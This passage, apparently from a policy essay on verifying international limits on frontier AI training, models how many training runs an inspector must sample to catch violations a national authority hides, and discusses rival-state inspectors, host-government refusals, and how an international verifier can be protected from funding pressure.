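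A dismissed director or a late report would be an early warning, but a verifier would get better evidence by inspecting a random sample of training runs and comparing the results with the authority's reports. Suppose 10% of runs are violations. A verifier that inspects 200 runs and detects 90% of the violations would find about 18. An honest authority that also detects 90% would have reported about 16 of those 18. If it suppressed half its findings, it would have reported about eight, and if it suppressed 90% of them, about two.

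The authority must file its reports before it learns which runs the verifier will inspect. Otherwise it could report honestly on those runs and hide violations elsewhere. Baker and colleagues suggest that a host government's failure to report a violation it could reasonably have detected could indicate complicity. The verifier should expect a few honest misses, so one missing report is weak evidence of complicity, but ten out of 18 would be hard to explain innocently if the authority was well staffed.

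If 1% of runs were violations, 200 inspections would find about two, too few to judge how well the authority reports them. The verifier could instead run a blind test, in which a cooperating lab puts a deliberate error in its declaration and the verifier checks whether the authority reports it. The lab would need protection from punishment for taking part.

The verifier should grade each authority separately for each lab, because an authority may protect only the lab its government partly owns. The sample at that lab would have to be large enough to reveal this. Even an authority with an excellent grade should face some random inspections, or the verifier would not notice when a new minister began to interfere.

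### How many runs would the verifier have to inspect?

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 runs are lawful and 100 are violations, and that the verifier wants a run to have less than a 2% chance of being a violation if neither body has reported a problem with it. If *U* violations remain undiscovered, that chance is *U* / (900 + *U*), so *U* can be at most 18.

An honest authority that detects 90% of violations misses 10 of them. The chance is already 1.1%, so the verifier can meet its target without inspecting anything.

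An authority that suppresses half its findings reports 45 violations and leaves 55 unreported. The verifier must find at least 36.6 of these (55 − 18.4). Its inspectors detect 90% of the violations in the runs they inspect, so inspecting every run would reveal 49.5. They need to inspect about 74% of the runs (36.6 / 49.5).

If the authority suppresses nine in ten of its findings, 91 violations remain. The verifier can find at most 81.9 of these and must find 72.6, which requires about 89% coverage. It would need 91% coverage without any authority, so an authority this dishonest reduces the verifier's work by almost nothing.

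In general, the required coverage is

coverage = (1 − *m* / *u*) / *v*

where *u* is the share of violations the authority leaves unreported, *m* is the share that can stay undiscovered without missing the target (18.4% here), and *v* is the share of violations the verifier detects when it inspects. If *u* is no larger than *m*, the verifier needs no inspections to meet the target.

| Authority | Violations it leaves unreported, out of 100 | Coverage the verifier needs |
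|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | None |
| Suppresses half its findings | 55 | 74% |
| Suppresses nine in ten | 91 | 89% |
| Reports nothing | 100 | 91% |

These percentages are high, but there are few frontier training runs to inspect. A country with 30 declared runs a year would need 22 inspections if its authority hid half its findings and 27 if it hid nine in ten. Records from tamper-resistant equipment could count towards the coverage if they detected violations as reliably as a visit. The required coverage also depends heavily on how common violations are, and would fall to about 33% and 64% if only 5% of runs broke the rules.

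The verifier has to choose the runs unpredictably, because a lab that knew which quarter of its runs would escape inspection could put its violations in those runs. The calculation also leaves out runs at data centres the verifier doesn't know about.

### When both bodies miss the same things

The calculation assumes that the inspectors' mistakes are independent of the authority's, which might not be true if, for instance, both rely on the same power meters. Suppose the inspectors miss the same 10 violations that the authority missed, but catch every other violation in the runs they inspect. If the authority hides half its findings and the inspectors cover 74% of runs, about 22 violations would remain, including those 10 and roughly 12 in uninspected runs that the authority found but hid. The chance of a violation would be 2.4%, and the verifier would have to raise its coverage to 81% to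 meet the target.

The problem would be worse if the government that suppressed a finding also helped the lab prepare for the inspectors. Suppose the inspectors caught only half of the suppressed violations, but still caught 90% of those the authority had honestly missed. Even if they inspected every run, 23.5 violations would remain (22.5 suppressed and one missed), and the chance would be 2.5%. Extra visits could not solve this, so the verifier would need evidence from a source the government did not control, such as factory records, satellite images or an informant.

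Baker and colleagues call their six layers of verification "largely independent". This is true technically, but interviews, inspections and equipment in data centres all require access from the same host government. A verifier should check whether one official could compromise all three before counting them as separate evidence.

### Inspectors from rival states

Teams that include inspectors from rival countries are one way to avoid repeating the authority's mistakes. An American inspector at a Chinese data centre would have little reason to protect the Chinese government, and vice versa. Under a 1987 treaty banning a class of missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. Harack and colleagues take the treaty as evidence that rivals can agree on inspection rules even at very sensitive sites.

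A rival's inspectors might also spy or falsely accuse a lab. Baker and colleagues say that an inspected state may trust a third party more, but that a third party would take longer to set up and would lack the great powers' intelligence. Their compromise is a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

The team's voting rule would matter as much as its membership. Suppose a team has one inspector from an ally of the host, one from a rival and one from a neutral country. All three see a real violation, and each votes independently on whether to report it. The ally's inspector votes to report it half the time, and the others do so 90% of the time. If the vote must be unanimous, the team reports the violation about 41% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9). If two votes are enough, it does so 90% of the time, and the rival's inspector can't condemn a lab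 alone. A single inspector could still have the right to demand a second visit and attach a dissent to the team's report.

The agreement would also have to limit how many inspectors a host government can reject. Otherwise, the host could refuse every inspector from a rival state and leave only those from friendly states.

### Would governments let them in?

The strongest practical objection is that states may refuse intrusive checks on labs they consider strategic. Barnett expects that some governments will not open military data centres or classified research programmes, even if these contain nothing forbidden. Koopmanschap and Barten leave political obstacles out of their analysis, but acknowledge that these obstacles may matter before any technical limit does.

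As under nuclear safeguards, a verifier could act on a government's refusal to allow an inspection without proving what it was hiding. For military sites, a compromise would be to assume that every chip inside is used for a forbidden run. If supply records showed 20,000 H100s at a closed site, those chips could do about 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If the threshold were 10^26 operations and the chips were available for only 90 days, other states might tolerate the site, but they probably wouldn't tolerate one with ten times as many chips.

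In Barnett's last-resort option, a state switches off its chips and lets inspectors from rival states confirm that they are off. The inspection reveals very little about the work the chips were doing, but the state loses the income and services they provided. A government would probably agree to this only if it feared its rivals' AI more than it valued its own.

Secrecy is a stronger reason to refuse digital checks than to refuse site visits. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspector walking through a data centre mainly sees the building, the machines and the cables. Checking records in a neutral data centre is riskier, because a security flaw there could expose several countries' models at once. They suggest that both sides keep the right to wipe the neutral centre's computers. If software could not settle a dispute, human assessors could examine the data and report only a yes or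 no. In extreme cases the assessors might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues think would usually be unworkable.

UK AISI has piloted confidential testing with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues. But Anthropic took part willingly, and a scheme between rival states would have to withstand their intelligence services.

### Who pays the verifier?

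Like a national authority, an international verifier can be vulnerable to government pressure, since its member states fund it, supply its staff and choose its head. In April 2002, the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani as head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It accused him of mismanagement, while he said that his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons convention had angered Washington. The United States, the OPCW's largest contributor, had threatened its funding. Member states voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the following year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his job back.

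A government that owned part of a lab could likewise threaten to withhold funding from an AI verifier. Contributions paid several years in advance would weaken that threat, as would a reserve large enough to cover the biggest contributor's payments for a year or two. The verifier's head could serve one long, non-renewable term, so that she would not need any government's support to be reappointed.

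Staff are harder to protect from government pressure. People who understand frontier training come mainly from a few countries and companies, and many would return there after working for the verifier. Governments that lent it experts free of charge could also recall them. The verifier should therefore pay its own inspectors and not assign them to labs in their home countries.

The agreement could also stop the governing board from editing or delaying findings. The head would send them to all member states at the same time, with confidential details removed under fixed rules, and the board would decide only how to respond. The largest states could still ignore a finding or stop paying, but the other members would already have read it.
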